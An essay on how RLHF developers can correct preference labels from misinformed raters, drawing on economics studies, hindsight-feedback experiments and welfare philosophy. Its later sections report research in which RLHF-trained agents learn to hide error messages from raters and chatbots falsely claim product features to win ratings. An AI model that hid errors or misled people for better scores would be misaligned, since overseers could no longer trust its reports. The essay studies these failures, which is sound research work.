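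A placebo comparison uses choices that the expert's knowledge should not affect, such as pharmacists' purchases of salt and sugar. For these products, the data from Bronnenberg and colleagues are consistent with a difference of at most about 5 percentage points, or 0.22 in log-odds, between pharmacists and similar shoppers. So if pharmacists' tastes differed from other shoppers' only in their general attitude to brands, the bias in painkiller purchases would be at least 1.27 − 0.22 = 1.05. This figure is rough because 1.27 comes from raw shares, while the 5-point limit comes from a regression with controls.

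For chefs, the same calculation leaves nothing to attribute to misinformation. Compared with similar shoppers, their log-odds of buying store brands were about 0.53 higher for staples and about 0.69 higher for headache remedies. The conclusion is right if both differences reflect a general taste for plain products, but not if some of a chef's knowledge carries over to medicine, because headache remedies would then not be a true placebo.

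The researchers also gave shoppers a short quiz about staples, such as the scientific name for baking soda. Chefs scored higher than other people, but higher scorers were not significantly more likely to buy store-brand staples. A difference in taste is therefore harder to rule out for chefs than for pharmacists.

Placebo comparisons would not detect the problem with G and H. Doctors and other parents might make the same choices between short and long answers about tax law, since neither group knows much about it. The doctors would prefer short answers only in medicine, which is also what we would expect if other people preferred long answers by mistake. A better test is to have ordinary parents use both answers, for example by measuring out a dose of coloured water. If more of them get it right with H, their preference for H is not an error.

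### Putting bounds on the taste difference

A developer who can't measure the taste difference T may still be able to bound it. If T is between −τ and τ, the bias is between Lₙ − Lₑ − τ and Lₙ − Lₑ + τ. If τ is 0.3, the bias in painkiller purchases is between 0.97 and 1.57.

Bounds are more useful for deciding which answer should rank higher. Ordinary people's informed gap differs from the experts' gap by at most τ. In the antibiotics example, experts favour B by 1, so B is also the better answer for ordinary people if τ is less than 1. A cautious developer could correct the ranking only where the experts' gap exceeds τ, and use other evidence for the remaining pairs.

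The choices don't determine the limit τ, however. A developer who assumed a limit of 0.3 for every pair would still rank G above H, because the doctors' gap is 1, even though the true taste difference is 2.2. The limit should therefore depend on how the answers differ. It can be small when the answers make different factual claims, but it should be large when one is much shorter or more technical.

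### From consistent people to everybody else

In *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) study a similar problem in which nobody knows in advance whose choices to trust. People's choices can depend on a frame, a feature that shouldn't affect what they want, such as which option is the default. Some people would choose the same option under either frame, and Goldin and Reck assume that these consistent people choose what they prefer. But researchers usually see each person choose only once, so they can't directly observe who is consistent.

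The solution requires three more assumptions. The frame must not change what people want, people must face one frame or the other as if at random, and the frame must never push anyone away from the option it favours. Anyone who chooses against the frame must then be consistent. If option 1 is, say, joining a pension plan, the share of consistent people who prefer it is

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

where Y(0) is the share who join when they have to opt in, and Y(1) is the share who join when they have to opt out.

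In the 2018 working paper, Goldin and Reck apply this to a large American health care and insurance company that switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%, so 14.1% of employees opted out under the new system. Consistent employees therefore made up 49.1% + 14.1% = 63.2% of the workforce, and 49.1 / 63.2 = 77.7% of them preferred to enrol.

The other 36.8% followed the default, so their choices don't show what they wanted. The table gives estimates for the whole workforce under different assumptions about this group.

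| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They are no keener to enrol than consistent employees | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| They follow the default when the choice matters too little to be worth the effort | 69.2% |

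The data give some support to the assumption that inconsistent employees are no keener to enrol than consistent ones. In groups where more employees were consistent, a larger share of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. If the frame pushes some people in the opposite direction from the rest, the data show only that at least 35% prefer to enrol.

The 75.0% estimate assumes that people with the same recorded traits want the same things, whether or not they belong to the trusted group. Goldin and Reck compare this assumption with the one in the pharmacist study. The table shows how much a conclusion can change when this assumption changes. A developer could likewise report the effect of a correction as a range across several assumptions about taste.

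They also suggest varying something that makes people more consistent without changing what they want, such as how much time they have to choose. In their invented example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. By the formula, 75% are consistent, and 53% of those want to share their data. Suppose the figures become 45% and 50% when customers have more time. Then 95% are consistent, and the customers who consistently choose to share their data rise from 40% to 45% of the total. So only a quarter of the 20% who became consistent want to share. Researchers can therefore measure how preferences vary with consistency, at least for the people whose consistency changes.

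This method removes the effect of a frame, but not the effect of a false belief that people hold under every frame. Suppose a developer shows answers A and B in random order, and the misinformed raters choose B 45% of the time when it comes first and 25% when it comes second. By the formula, 80% of raters are consistent, and 31% of those prefer B. The average of the two orders is 35%, so removing the order effect moves the estimate further from the 73% of informed people who choose B. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this limit, giving the example of people who are too impatient whatever the default is. To correct for the false belief about antibiotics, the developer still needs choices from people who know the facts.

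### When informed people disagree with each other

So far, all informed people in the antibiotics example have valued B above A by the same amount. Suppose instead that half of them value B more by 2 and half are indifferent. The average gap is still 1, but 69% choose B, which gives log-odds of 0.80. If non-experts have the same mix of tastes and a bias of 1.6 towards A, 38% of them choose B, which gives log-odds of −0.48. Subtracting the second log-odds from the first gives an estimated bias of about 1.3 instead of 1.6, even though the two groups have identical tastes.

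Larger differences can make the wrong answer win. Suppose 70% of informed people prefer a brief reply by 1 unit of utility, while the other 30% prefer a longer reply by 10 because they have an illness that makes a warning missing from the brief one important. The longer reply's average informed utility is 2.3 higher. But the 30% already choose it almost every time, so a stronger preference would not change the count. The brief reply wins 51% of comparisons, and a standard reward model scores it higher. *The Sign Estimator* uses these proportions in an example, which shows that the brief reply would still win however strongly the minority felt.

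The paper also proves a more general result for reward models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features. If those features follow a normal distribution, standard training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, with the least weight on people whose choices are most predictable. This is a drawback for the sophisticated-shopper approach, because the people who know most about a subject may also make the most predictable choices. If a developer pools their labels with everyone else's, their preferences could count for less than those of people who are unsure.

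The sign estimator only counts how many choices the scores predict wrongly, whereas standard training penalises a wrong prediction more if the model was confident. The sign estimator therefore favours scores that put the more popular answer first. This ranks answers by average utility if tastes are symmetric, so that people who like an answer more than average balance people who like it less by the same amount. Some assumption like this is necessary because comparisons can't reveal average utility in general, according to a proof the paper cites.

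The sign estimator would also get the brief-reply example wrong, because tastes there are lopsided and most choices favour the brief reply. When tastes are symmetric, both methods choose correctly between two answers considered alone. The sign estimator has an advantage when one model has to fit many pairs at once, because the uneven weighting of people can then distort the standard scores.

The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 artificial personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. The researchers fitted a set of feature weights to each persona and treated the average of those weights as the truth. They measured error as the angle between the estimated and true weights, where 0° means that they point in the same direction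 and 90° means that they are unrelated. Standard training was off by 63° and the sign estimator by 41°, which explains why the sign estimator disagreed with the population less often (8%, compared with 12%). The improvement was larger when the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas.

They also tried sorting users into groups and fitting a reward model to each group. Two groups gave better results than standard training, but results got worse with three or five. The sign estimator did better than all of them, without recording who gave which label. These results are encouraging, particularly because the personas' tastes were not symmetric. But a language model's estimates of what people would choose may not vary the way real people's choices do.

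Using the sign estimator on experts' choices would raise two further problems. It recovers only the order of the answers, so it can't supply the gap that the subtraction needs. It also needs a lot of data. Its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as many. A developer with only 100 expert choices may do better to keep the degree of preference, which comparison forms often collect and most developers discard. In the brief-reply example, the 30% who preferred the longer reply would presumably have marked it "much better".

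## Informing raters or modelling their beliefs instead

The sophisticated-shopper approach compares two groups of people, so differences in their tastes can distort its results. A developer could instead give the raters the facts and see how their own choices change, since reading a page about antibiotics doesn't change a rater's tastes. Or the developer could leave the raters uninformed, find out what they believed when they chose, and infer what they want from their choices and beliefs together.

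### Light bulbs before and after the facts

Two of the economists behind the soda study had earlier given shoppers the facts about light bulbs. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) explains that compact fluorescent bulbs used about a quarter of the electricity of incandescent ones and lasted eight times as long, so replacing a 60-watt bulb saved about $5 a year. Yet in 2010, only 28% of the American household sockets that could hold a fluorescent bulb had one. Buyers may not have known about the saving, or they may have known but disliked the bulbs.

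In the first experiment, people on a nationally representative online platform chose between fluorescent and incandescent bulbs at a range of prices, with real money at stake. A random selection of them then received information about energy costs, presented in a way meant to ensure they understood it, and everybody chose again. J-PAL's summary of the research, *The Lightbulb Paradox*, gives a sample of 2,620. The price at which someone switches shows how much more she values the fluorescent bulb than the incandescent one, so comparing her choices in the two rounds shows how much the information changed that value.

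Before reading the information, buyers valued the fluorescent bulb at $2.90 more than the incandescent one on average. The information raised that difference by $2.30 and increased the fluorescent bulb's market share at normal prices by about 12 percentage points. The fluorescent bulb saves about $40 over its life. If buyers had been ignoring this saving, learning about it should have added far more than $2.30. Most of them must have already allowed for the saving, disbelieved what they read, or given it little weight.

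Allcott and Taubinsky treat the increase as the size of the buyers' mistake. This assumes the information reached everyone who lacked it, drew their full attention to energy costs and had no other effect. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. If it holds, a subsidy of about $3 would be right, but ignorance and inattention alone would not justify banning incandescent bulbs. Many people would still pay substantially more for an incandescent bulb after reading the facts, and they would lose more from a ban than others would gain.

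In the second experiment, shoppers at a large home improvement chain were randomly given information, a subsidy, both or neither. Information had no statistically significant effect on what they bought, and any increase in market share was probably no more than about 5 percentage points. Allcott and Taubinsky suggest that shoppers in the comparison group could read other information in the shop, or that a busy shop weakened the effect. Paid raters are more like the online participants, because a developer can require them to read a page and answer questions about it.

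A change in market share is also a poor measure of the average mistake. If one buyer's valuation rises by $5 and another's by $1, and both switch products, the two switches count equally. A common shortcut estimates the average mistake as the price change that would shift demand as much as the bias does. At normal prices, this estimate was only about half the average mistake that Allcott and Taubinsky measured directly. Preference labels have the same weakness when developers keep only the winner, so developers who inform raters should record how strong the raters' preferences are before and after.

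### Labels on store-brand painkillers

Carrera and Villas-Boas (2023), in *Generic Aversion and Observational Learning in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market*, posted labels at a national retailer to find out why shoppers avoid generic medicines. They tested three explanations. Shoppers might not know that generics are comparable to brands, might not notice the price difference, or might doubt the quality and take other customers' purchases as evidence about it. They compared the change in generic purchases where they had posted labels with the change where they had not.

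Labels about what other customers bought raised the generic share significantly, and shoppers who had never bought a generic before seemed to respond most. The other labels had mixed results. An early version of the research, covered by the trade publication Pink Sheet (2013), found no evidence that shoppers were unaware of store-brand medicines or of how they compare with name brands.

The weak response to the labels complicates the pharmacist result. If pharmacists bought store brands only because they knew the pills were comparable, a label with that fact should have clearly moved other shoppers toward store brands. But the weak response doesn't show that the remaining brand buyers have an informed preference. Some may never have read the label, and others may not have believed it, since the shop that posted it also sells the store brand. Pharmacists have years of training to back up the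 same fact. If shoppers missed or doubted the label, the pharmacists' purchases are better evidence of what shoppers would do if they were sure the pills were comparable, and the label result only measures the effect of posting a label.

The response to other customers' purchases fits the idea that shoppers doubted the quality, but it could also be conformity, in which case sales rose without anyone learning anything about the pills. In the antibiotics example, telling the misinformed raters that 65% of people chose A, the wrong answer, would probably strengthen their false belief.

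### Giving raters a page to read

If some raters don't believe the information they are given, a developer can underestimate their bias. Suppose a developer gives the misinformed raters a page explaining that antibiotics don't cure colds, and 30% of them believe it. Those raters now choose B, the correct answer, 73% of the time, and the rest still choose it 35.4% of the time. The overall share choosing B rises from 35.4% to 46.7%, or from −0.6 to −0.13 in log-odds. A developer who assumed that everyone believed the page would estimate the bias at 0.47 instead of 1.6, and would conclude that informed people slightly prefer A.

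A follow-up question about antibiotics would show how many raters changed their minds. If 30% did, the developer can divide the 11.3-point rise by 0.3 to get the full 38-point difference between misinformed and informed raters. This works only if the page affected choices solely by changing that belief, and the result applies only to the raters who changed their minds.

Raters may also try to please the developer by choosing the answer they think it wants. To check for this, the developer could give raters the page about antibiotics and then ask them to compare a hedged and a confident answer about sprained ankles. If reading the page makes them choose hedged answers there too, it has changed more than their beliefs about antibiotics.

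Informing raters works well in the paracetamol example, where borrowing doctors' choices failed by favouring answer G. If ordinary parents learned and believed that longer answers aren't more accurate, their preference for the longer answer, H, would fall from 1.5 to the correct 1.2.

### Feedback after the consequences

A developer can also show raters what happens to someone who follows an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with simulated consequences, mainly in an imaginary shop. The method has five steps:

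1. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot knows the products' features but the customer doesn't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A simulator produces the outcome. For example, the customer learns whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. After doing the same with a second chatbot, the customer says which service was better.
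5. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons, with or without a separate reward model.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out step 3, so the customer's judgment depends on expectations that the chatbot created. The chatbot can then score well by claiming that every television has 8K resolution. Once the customer knows what she has bought, the false claim counts against the chatbot.

In the main experiments, a language model played the customer, the simulator and the judge. The researchers measured what they call true utility, which was −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if she bought nothing. If the product had the feature, true utility was the lowest price at which she could have got it, divided by the price she paid. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback got an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility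 was −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to use a chatbot trained in one of these two ways. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and those who had bought something could return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
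|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious harm, at least in a task this simple. But the participants were given their requirements, read answers written in advance and spent about five minutes on a purchase that wasn't real. The training feedback also came from a language model. In a separate check, the model's judgments matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%.

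Hindsight feedback also depends on the simulator. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, smaller model, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which is still far better than −0.71. They argue that errors in the simulator don't encourage the chatbot to mislead, because the simulator works out the outcome without using what the chatbot said. This removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the simulator's own errors can still mislead raters. If it treats antibiotics as a cure for colds, it will show that a patient who followed answer A recovers in two days, and raters will prefer A more strongly than before.

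The researchers also prove that judgments based on hindsight get closer to judgments based on full consequences as the rater sees further ahead. The proof deals only with the error from stopping too early and assumes the simulated outcomes are accurate. Accuracy is easy in the shop, where the simulator only has to look up a feature, but accurately simulating the outcome of a medical answer requires medical knowledge.

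Raters can be misled even when they see accurate outcomes. Most colds clear up without treatment, so a patient who takes antibiotics will usually recover and may credit the pills. A rater needs to see how the same patient would have done without them. The researchers found a similar problem when customers learned only about the product they had bought. One chatbot recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model also had them. The customer got what she needed and had no reason to complain because she didn't learn about the cheaper model.

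### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. Participants compared short routes for a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. A route that collects a coin can earn more points immediately than one that heads for the goal, even though heading for the goal is the better decision. If people judge routes by how good the decisions are, but the algorithm is designed as if they were counting points, it will learn the wrong rewards.

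The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use the same standard as the algorithm. Some participants saw each path's points, or a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Others learned to calculate one of these figures. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

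Showing or teaching the figures clearly moved choices towards the intended standard. Changing the question had smaller effects, and in the main test only the wording about immediate outcomes made a statistically significant difference. In most cases the algorithm also learned better rewards. People who had learned to count points did count them, but the algorithm learned comparatively poor rewards from their choices. The teaching and wording experiments had only 9 or 10 people in each group.

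The effect of teaching participants a standard in one game carried over to another game when the standard was counting points, but not when it was judging decisions. The researchers suspect that judging decisions was too tiring. A developer who wants raters to follow a complicated rule for medical answers could have the same difficulty.

These methods would not correct misinformation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone how the game worked before collecting preferences, so participants had few false beliefs to correct. A rater who thinks that antibiotics cure colds will choose the same response whether the question is about better decisions or better outcomes. The experiments still give developers a reason to use the same wording for experts and ordinary raters. Otherwise, developers could mistake an effect of the wording for a difference in knowledge.

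### Inferring wants from choices and beliefs

Suppose someone walks past a café to a noodle bar that closed last week. Her behaviour makes sense only if we allow that she thought it was still open, and we can then infer that she wanted noodles. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The algorithm calculates how likely different combinations of wants and beliefs are to produce the observed behaviour, and gives more weight to those that fit. It also allows for people who plan to resist a temptation and then give in. Human volunteers also took such mistakes into account when they explained the same behaviour.

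The antibiotics example shows how a known belief can reveal informed utility. Let q be the probability that a rater gives to antibiotics curing colds. Suppose A is better by v if they do, B is better by v if they don't, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The rater then sees a gap in favour of B of

(1 − q)v − qv = v(1 − 2q)

If q is 0.8 and the measured gap is −0.6, then v = −0.6 / −0.6 = 1. Antibiotics don't cure colds, so the informed gap in favour of B is also 1. The developer has recovered this gap without asking any doctors about the two answers, but has to know that antibiotics don't cure colds.

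The result is very sensitive to errors in q, as these calculations show.

| Developer's estimate of q | Inferred informed gap in favour of B |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.4 | −3 |

In the last row, the developer thinks most raters doubt antibiotics. Their choice of A then seems to mean they want false medical claims, so the correction makes the system worse than no correction would.

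The calculation also assumed that the answers differ only in whether they are right. If raters prefer B's style by t, the measured gap becomes t + v(1 − 2q) and the informed gap is t + v. When every rater has q = 0.8, the measured gap of −0.6 fits both v = 1 with t = 0 and v = 0 with t = −0.6. The informed gap is 1 in the first case and −0.6 in the second, and the developer can't tell which case holds even by knowing exactly what the raters believe.

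Data from raters with different beliefs can identify v and t. If a group with q = 0.3 and the same tastes favours B by 0.4, only v = 1 and t = 0 fit both groups. Using two groups also reduces the effect of errors in measuring beliefs. If the developer estimated the first group's q at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the inferred informed gap would be 1.15 rather than 1.

The two groups can be the same people before and after reading a page about antibiotics, which satisfies the condition about tastes. The page has to change their beliefs by an amount the developer can measure, but it doesn't have to convince them completely.

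### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who can't see everything an AI system did. In one example, an AI agent can install two pieces of software and can hide error messages, and the rater sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate such a log too highly, and RLHF can then train the agent to hide its errors.

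In another example, a silent log means the installation succeeded, but the rater suspects the agent skipped it. The agent learns to produce a long, detailed log as proof, even though the rater would rather not read one.

In the first result, which the researchers call deceptive inflation, the agent gets a better score while making the rater overestimate its results by more. In the second, overjustification, the agent stops the rater from underestimating it but gets worse results in doing so. They compare this to a student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if no behaviour both is best and looks best to the rater, RLHF produces at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

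In the model, raters choose according to the average reward they expect, given what they have seen and what they believe. These beliefs can be false, so the model also covers the antibiotics example if we treat the drug's effectiveness as something the rater can't see.

Lang and colleagues ask what a developer could learn if it knew the raters' beliefs exactly. Unlimited comparisons would determine the rewards up to an added constant and what they call the ambiguity, the set of all changes to the rewards that average to zero under the raters' beliefs, whatever the raters see. With q = 0.8, adding 1 to v and 0.6 to t is one such change. It leaves every label the same but raises the informed gap by 1.6.

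They tested this in four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour. Accounting for the simulated rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained and the agent kept hiding errors. One of the three successes also had some ambiguity left, and the researchers put that success down to luck.

Where no ambiguity remains, they prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. The size of the reward errors depends on how much the labels reveal about the rewards, given what the raters believe. In the antibiotics calculation, a rater with q close to 0.5 barely favours either answer on the facts, so her choices reveal little about v, and a slight error in q causes a large error in the inferred v.

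Modelling real raters' beliefs would be difficult because beliefs differ between raters, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a complicated task. The researchers suggest starting with beliefs about the few features that affect the reward. For medical answers, this might mean asking raters how sure they are of each claim.

### Beliefs about what a system can do

A rater who sees everything may still be wrong about what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater wrongly assumes the car will drive perfectly after training, she will prefer the cliff road, and training on her label may send the car over the edge.

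They prove a limit on the damage. Suppose the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, compared with the beliefs that would lead to the best trained system. Her labels then lower the system's expected total reward by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgment of 0.2 could cost up to 2. If the rater misjudges several actions, only the largest error counts. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and that the system follows their labels exactly. If we apply the same reasoning to a single chatbot answer with nothing after it, γ is 0 and the limit is δ. In the antibiotics example, the rater misjudges A by 1.6, and the loss from always giving A is 1.

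In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with a cliff and made random moves a fixed share of the time. When it made none, its average score was 7.92 if the simulated rater knew this and 1.71 if the rater expected 30% of moves to be random. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.36 with an accurate rater and −8.45 with one who expected no random moves. But accurate beliefs didn't always lead to the best score. When 10% of its moves were random, the agent averaged 1.47 with an accurate rater and 3.11 with one who expected none.

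For the human study, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and kept 46 in each of three groups after attention checks. One group watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), though the difference was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

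The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about, so its results may not apply to less certain raters. The beliefs were also about a car's abilities, not a fact in an answer. Still, the study shows that a short video can change labels for reasons unrelated to the clips people are comparing.

The researchers recommend telling raters about a system's limits and showing them its current behaviour. They warn that a developer could misuse this by showing only the system's successes, and say the examples should be representative. A page about antibiotics carries the same risk, because whoever chooses the facts can influence the labels.

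### Choosing between the methods

Experts' choices, information for raters and models of raters' beliefs need different data and fail in different ways.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumptions | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use experts' own choices | Choices by experts and ordinary raters between the same answers | Experts are unbiased and want what other people would want if informed | The developer mistakes experts' tastes or needs for knowledge |
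| Inform the raters | Accurate information, and labels from raters who have read it | Raters understand and believe the information, and it changes nothing else | Disbelief or inattention looks like an informed preference |
| Model the raters' beliefs | Labels, a measure of each rater's beliefs, and the truth | The developer knows how beliefs affect choices | A wrong estimate of beliefs reverses the preference, or several preferences fit |

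Informing raters is the best starting point when the missing knowledge fits on a page and the developer is sure of it. Raters are also easier to recruit than doctors. With 5,000 informed and 5,000 uninformed raters, the standard error of the estimated bias would be about 0.04, compared with 0.23 for 100 experts. The developer may not need the estimate, since training on the informed raters' labels is simpler.

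Much expertise is hard to write down. A programmer may recognise code that will be hard to maintain without being able to explain how they can tell, and an hour of instruction won't give a beginner the same judgment. Modelling beliefs doesn't help either, because the developer would have to know which beliefs the beginner lacks. But experts' own choices can be useful even when nobody has worked out what the experts know.

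Experts' choices can also show developers which ratings to check for misinformation. Suppose doctors and ordinary raters disagree about two pairs of answers, one on antibiotics and one on paracetamol. The developer gives the raters the relevant facts for each pair and asks what they now believe. On antibiotics, those who accept the facts move from favouring A by 0.6 to favouring B by 1, in line with the doctors. On paracetamol, they still favour H by 1.2, so the developer should leave most of that disagreement uncorrected.

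## Whether informed choice is the right target

Suppose a developer has met every condition so far. The experts know the facts, choose for themselves and want what other people would want, and the corrected reward model scores each answer by its informed utility. Whether a chatbot should learn from that score is still an open question, and more data won't settle it. As Zhu points out, we can't choose the standard of welfare by measuring anything. The reward signals in a system trained on human feedback are quantities in a computation, and someone has to argue that they track what is good for people.

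### The case for informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in what he does and says, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. B would do very little for his type of pneumonia, and the best treatment is medicine A, so his informed preference is for A.

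Harsanyi thinks ethics and welfare economics should count the informed preference, because it is Ron's own preference without his factual errors. Ron wants B only as a way to get well, so a doctor who gives him A serves his aim better than one who gives him B. Economists reason the same way when they treat a misinformed purchase of Bayer or cola as a mistake.

Harsanyi also argues that people want real success, love and respect, and would not settle for the illusion of them. By the same reasoning, a patient wants advice that works, not just the feeling of having good advice.

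He adds that some preferences shouldn't count even if the person knows the facts, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a preference that someone has talked himself into because it seems sophisticated. The second kind could affect experts in particular. A trained taster who has persuaded herself that she likes a fashionable wine will buy it, and her purchases will look just like those of someone who enjoys it.

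*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that if Harsanyi's reasoning takes us from actual preferences to informed ones, it should also take us from informed preferences to happiness as what ultimately matters. Informed preference and happiness can conflict. A patient with an incurable illness might choose to learn how long she has to live, knowing roughly what she would hear, even though the answer will make her miserable. Harsanyi would reply that people want things besides their own happiness. Parents who make sacrifices for their children, for instance, do it mainly for the children's sake.

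The philosopher Peter Railton proposes a slightly different standard, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he saw his present situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. For an ordinary parent in the paracetamol example, this standard favours H, which she can use as she is, over G, which suits a doctor.

Railton's version is therefore a better target for a reward model, but experts' own choices don't reveal it directly.

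### Welfare without hidden preferences

Harsanyi and Railton both rely on preferences that nobody can observe directly. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, instead define welfare by what people choose. Roughly, x is better than y for someone if she never chooses y when x is available. If she chooses x in some circumstances and y in others, the rule doesn't rank them. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents this as a way to respect choice without making assumptions about people's underlying objectives, which may be impossible to verify.

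The rule can exclude some choices, and in the 2008 working paper Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding those that people make while mistaken about their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, and are hurt or killed by traffic coming from the right. A test of what someone knew, or her admission that she misunderstood, can be enough to make a choice suspect. A mistake is then a suspect choice that the person's other choices contradict.

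Suppose a rater picks answer A while she believes antibiotics cure colds, then picks B after reading and believing a page of facts. If both choices count, neither answer is better for her. If a quiz shows she was misinformed the first time, the developer can drop that choice, which makes B the better answer.

This rule is an attractive way to decide which labels to trust, but it can't replace the reward model's scores because it doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. It also can't rank the answers for someone whose choice changes from one occasion to the next. In the antibiotics example, 73% of informed people choose B. Each of them might pick B 73% of the time, in which case the rule can't rank the answers for anybody. Or 73% of them might always pick B and the rest always pick A. A developer could find out by showing doctors the same pair twice, some weeks apart. About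 61% of them would repeat their earlier choice in the first case, and all of them would in the second.

The rule also doesn't solve the self-control problem in the soda study. A shopper may plan to avoid cola and later buy it. Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking her which choice to respect doesn't help, because her answer would be one more choice made at a particular time.

Bernheim and Rangel's framework does allow the sophisticated-shopper approach, as a form of paternalism. Nearly every choice made by young children or people with dementia may be suspect, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose decisions are not suspect. They would judge similarity partly by what the two groups choose when neither is confused, as economists did when they compared pharmacists' purchases of salt with other people's.

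Most misinformed raters, however, can learn the fact and choose again. On this view, their later choices are better evidence than a doctor's.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether one point of view could contain all the information that accounts like Railton's require. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and living one life can make it impossible to appreciate another. Someone who has lived in ten countries can't also know what it is like never to have left one village. If nobody could hold all this knowledge at once, there may be no fact about what a fully informed person would want. Even if somebody could, the knowledge might change her so much that her wishes would have little authority over the person she used to be.

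This matters little for a patient with a cold, who needs only a few facts about viruses and antibiotics and won't become a different person by learning them. Most questions that people ask a chatbot about medicine or code are like this, so a developer can aim for knowledge of the facts relevant to the choice rather than full information.

The objection is much harder to answer when a user asks whether to have a child. Parents know what it is like to have children, but becoming parents has changed what they want. Parents and people who stayed childless each know only one of the options well, so neither group's choices can show what an informed person would choose.

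### The rational agent inside

Economists who correct mistaken choices assume there is a right answer to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt this. In one experiment they discuss, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Receiving a mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

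In a second experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger can explain the difference, but it is again hard to say which choice is right.

Infante and colleagues argue that economists can call one of these choices a mistake only by imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts. But economists assume the agent is rational and don't try to describe its psychology.

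*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that the correction needs no inner agent if rationality is understood as structural, meaning that it concerns how a person's attitudes fit together and not how she reasons. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of the mug, since someone could consistently value it at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between. Some defenders of correction may also avoid the criticism. Infante and colleagues, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

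They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has made a mistake, because everyone can agree to rank the tariffs by price. The belief that antibiotics cure colds is a mistake of this sort. An effect of presentation is more like the mug example. If doctors pick B more often when it appears first, their knowledge of medicine doesn't help a developer work out which order shows what the doctors really want.

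### Paternalism

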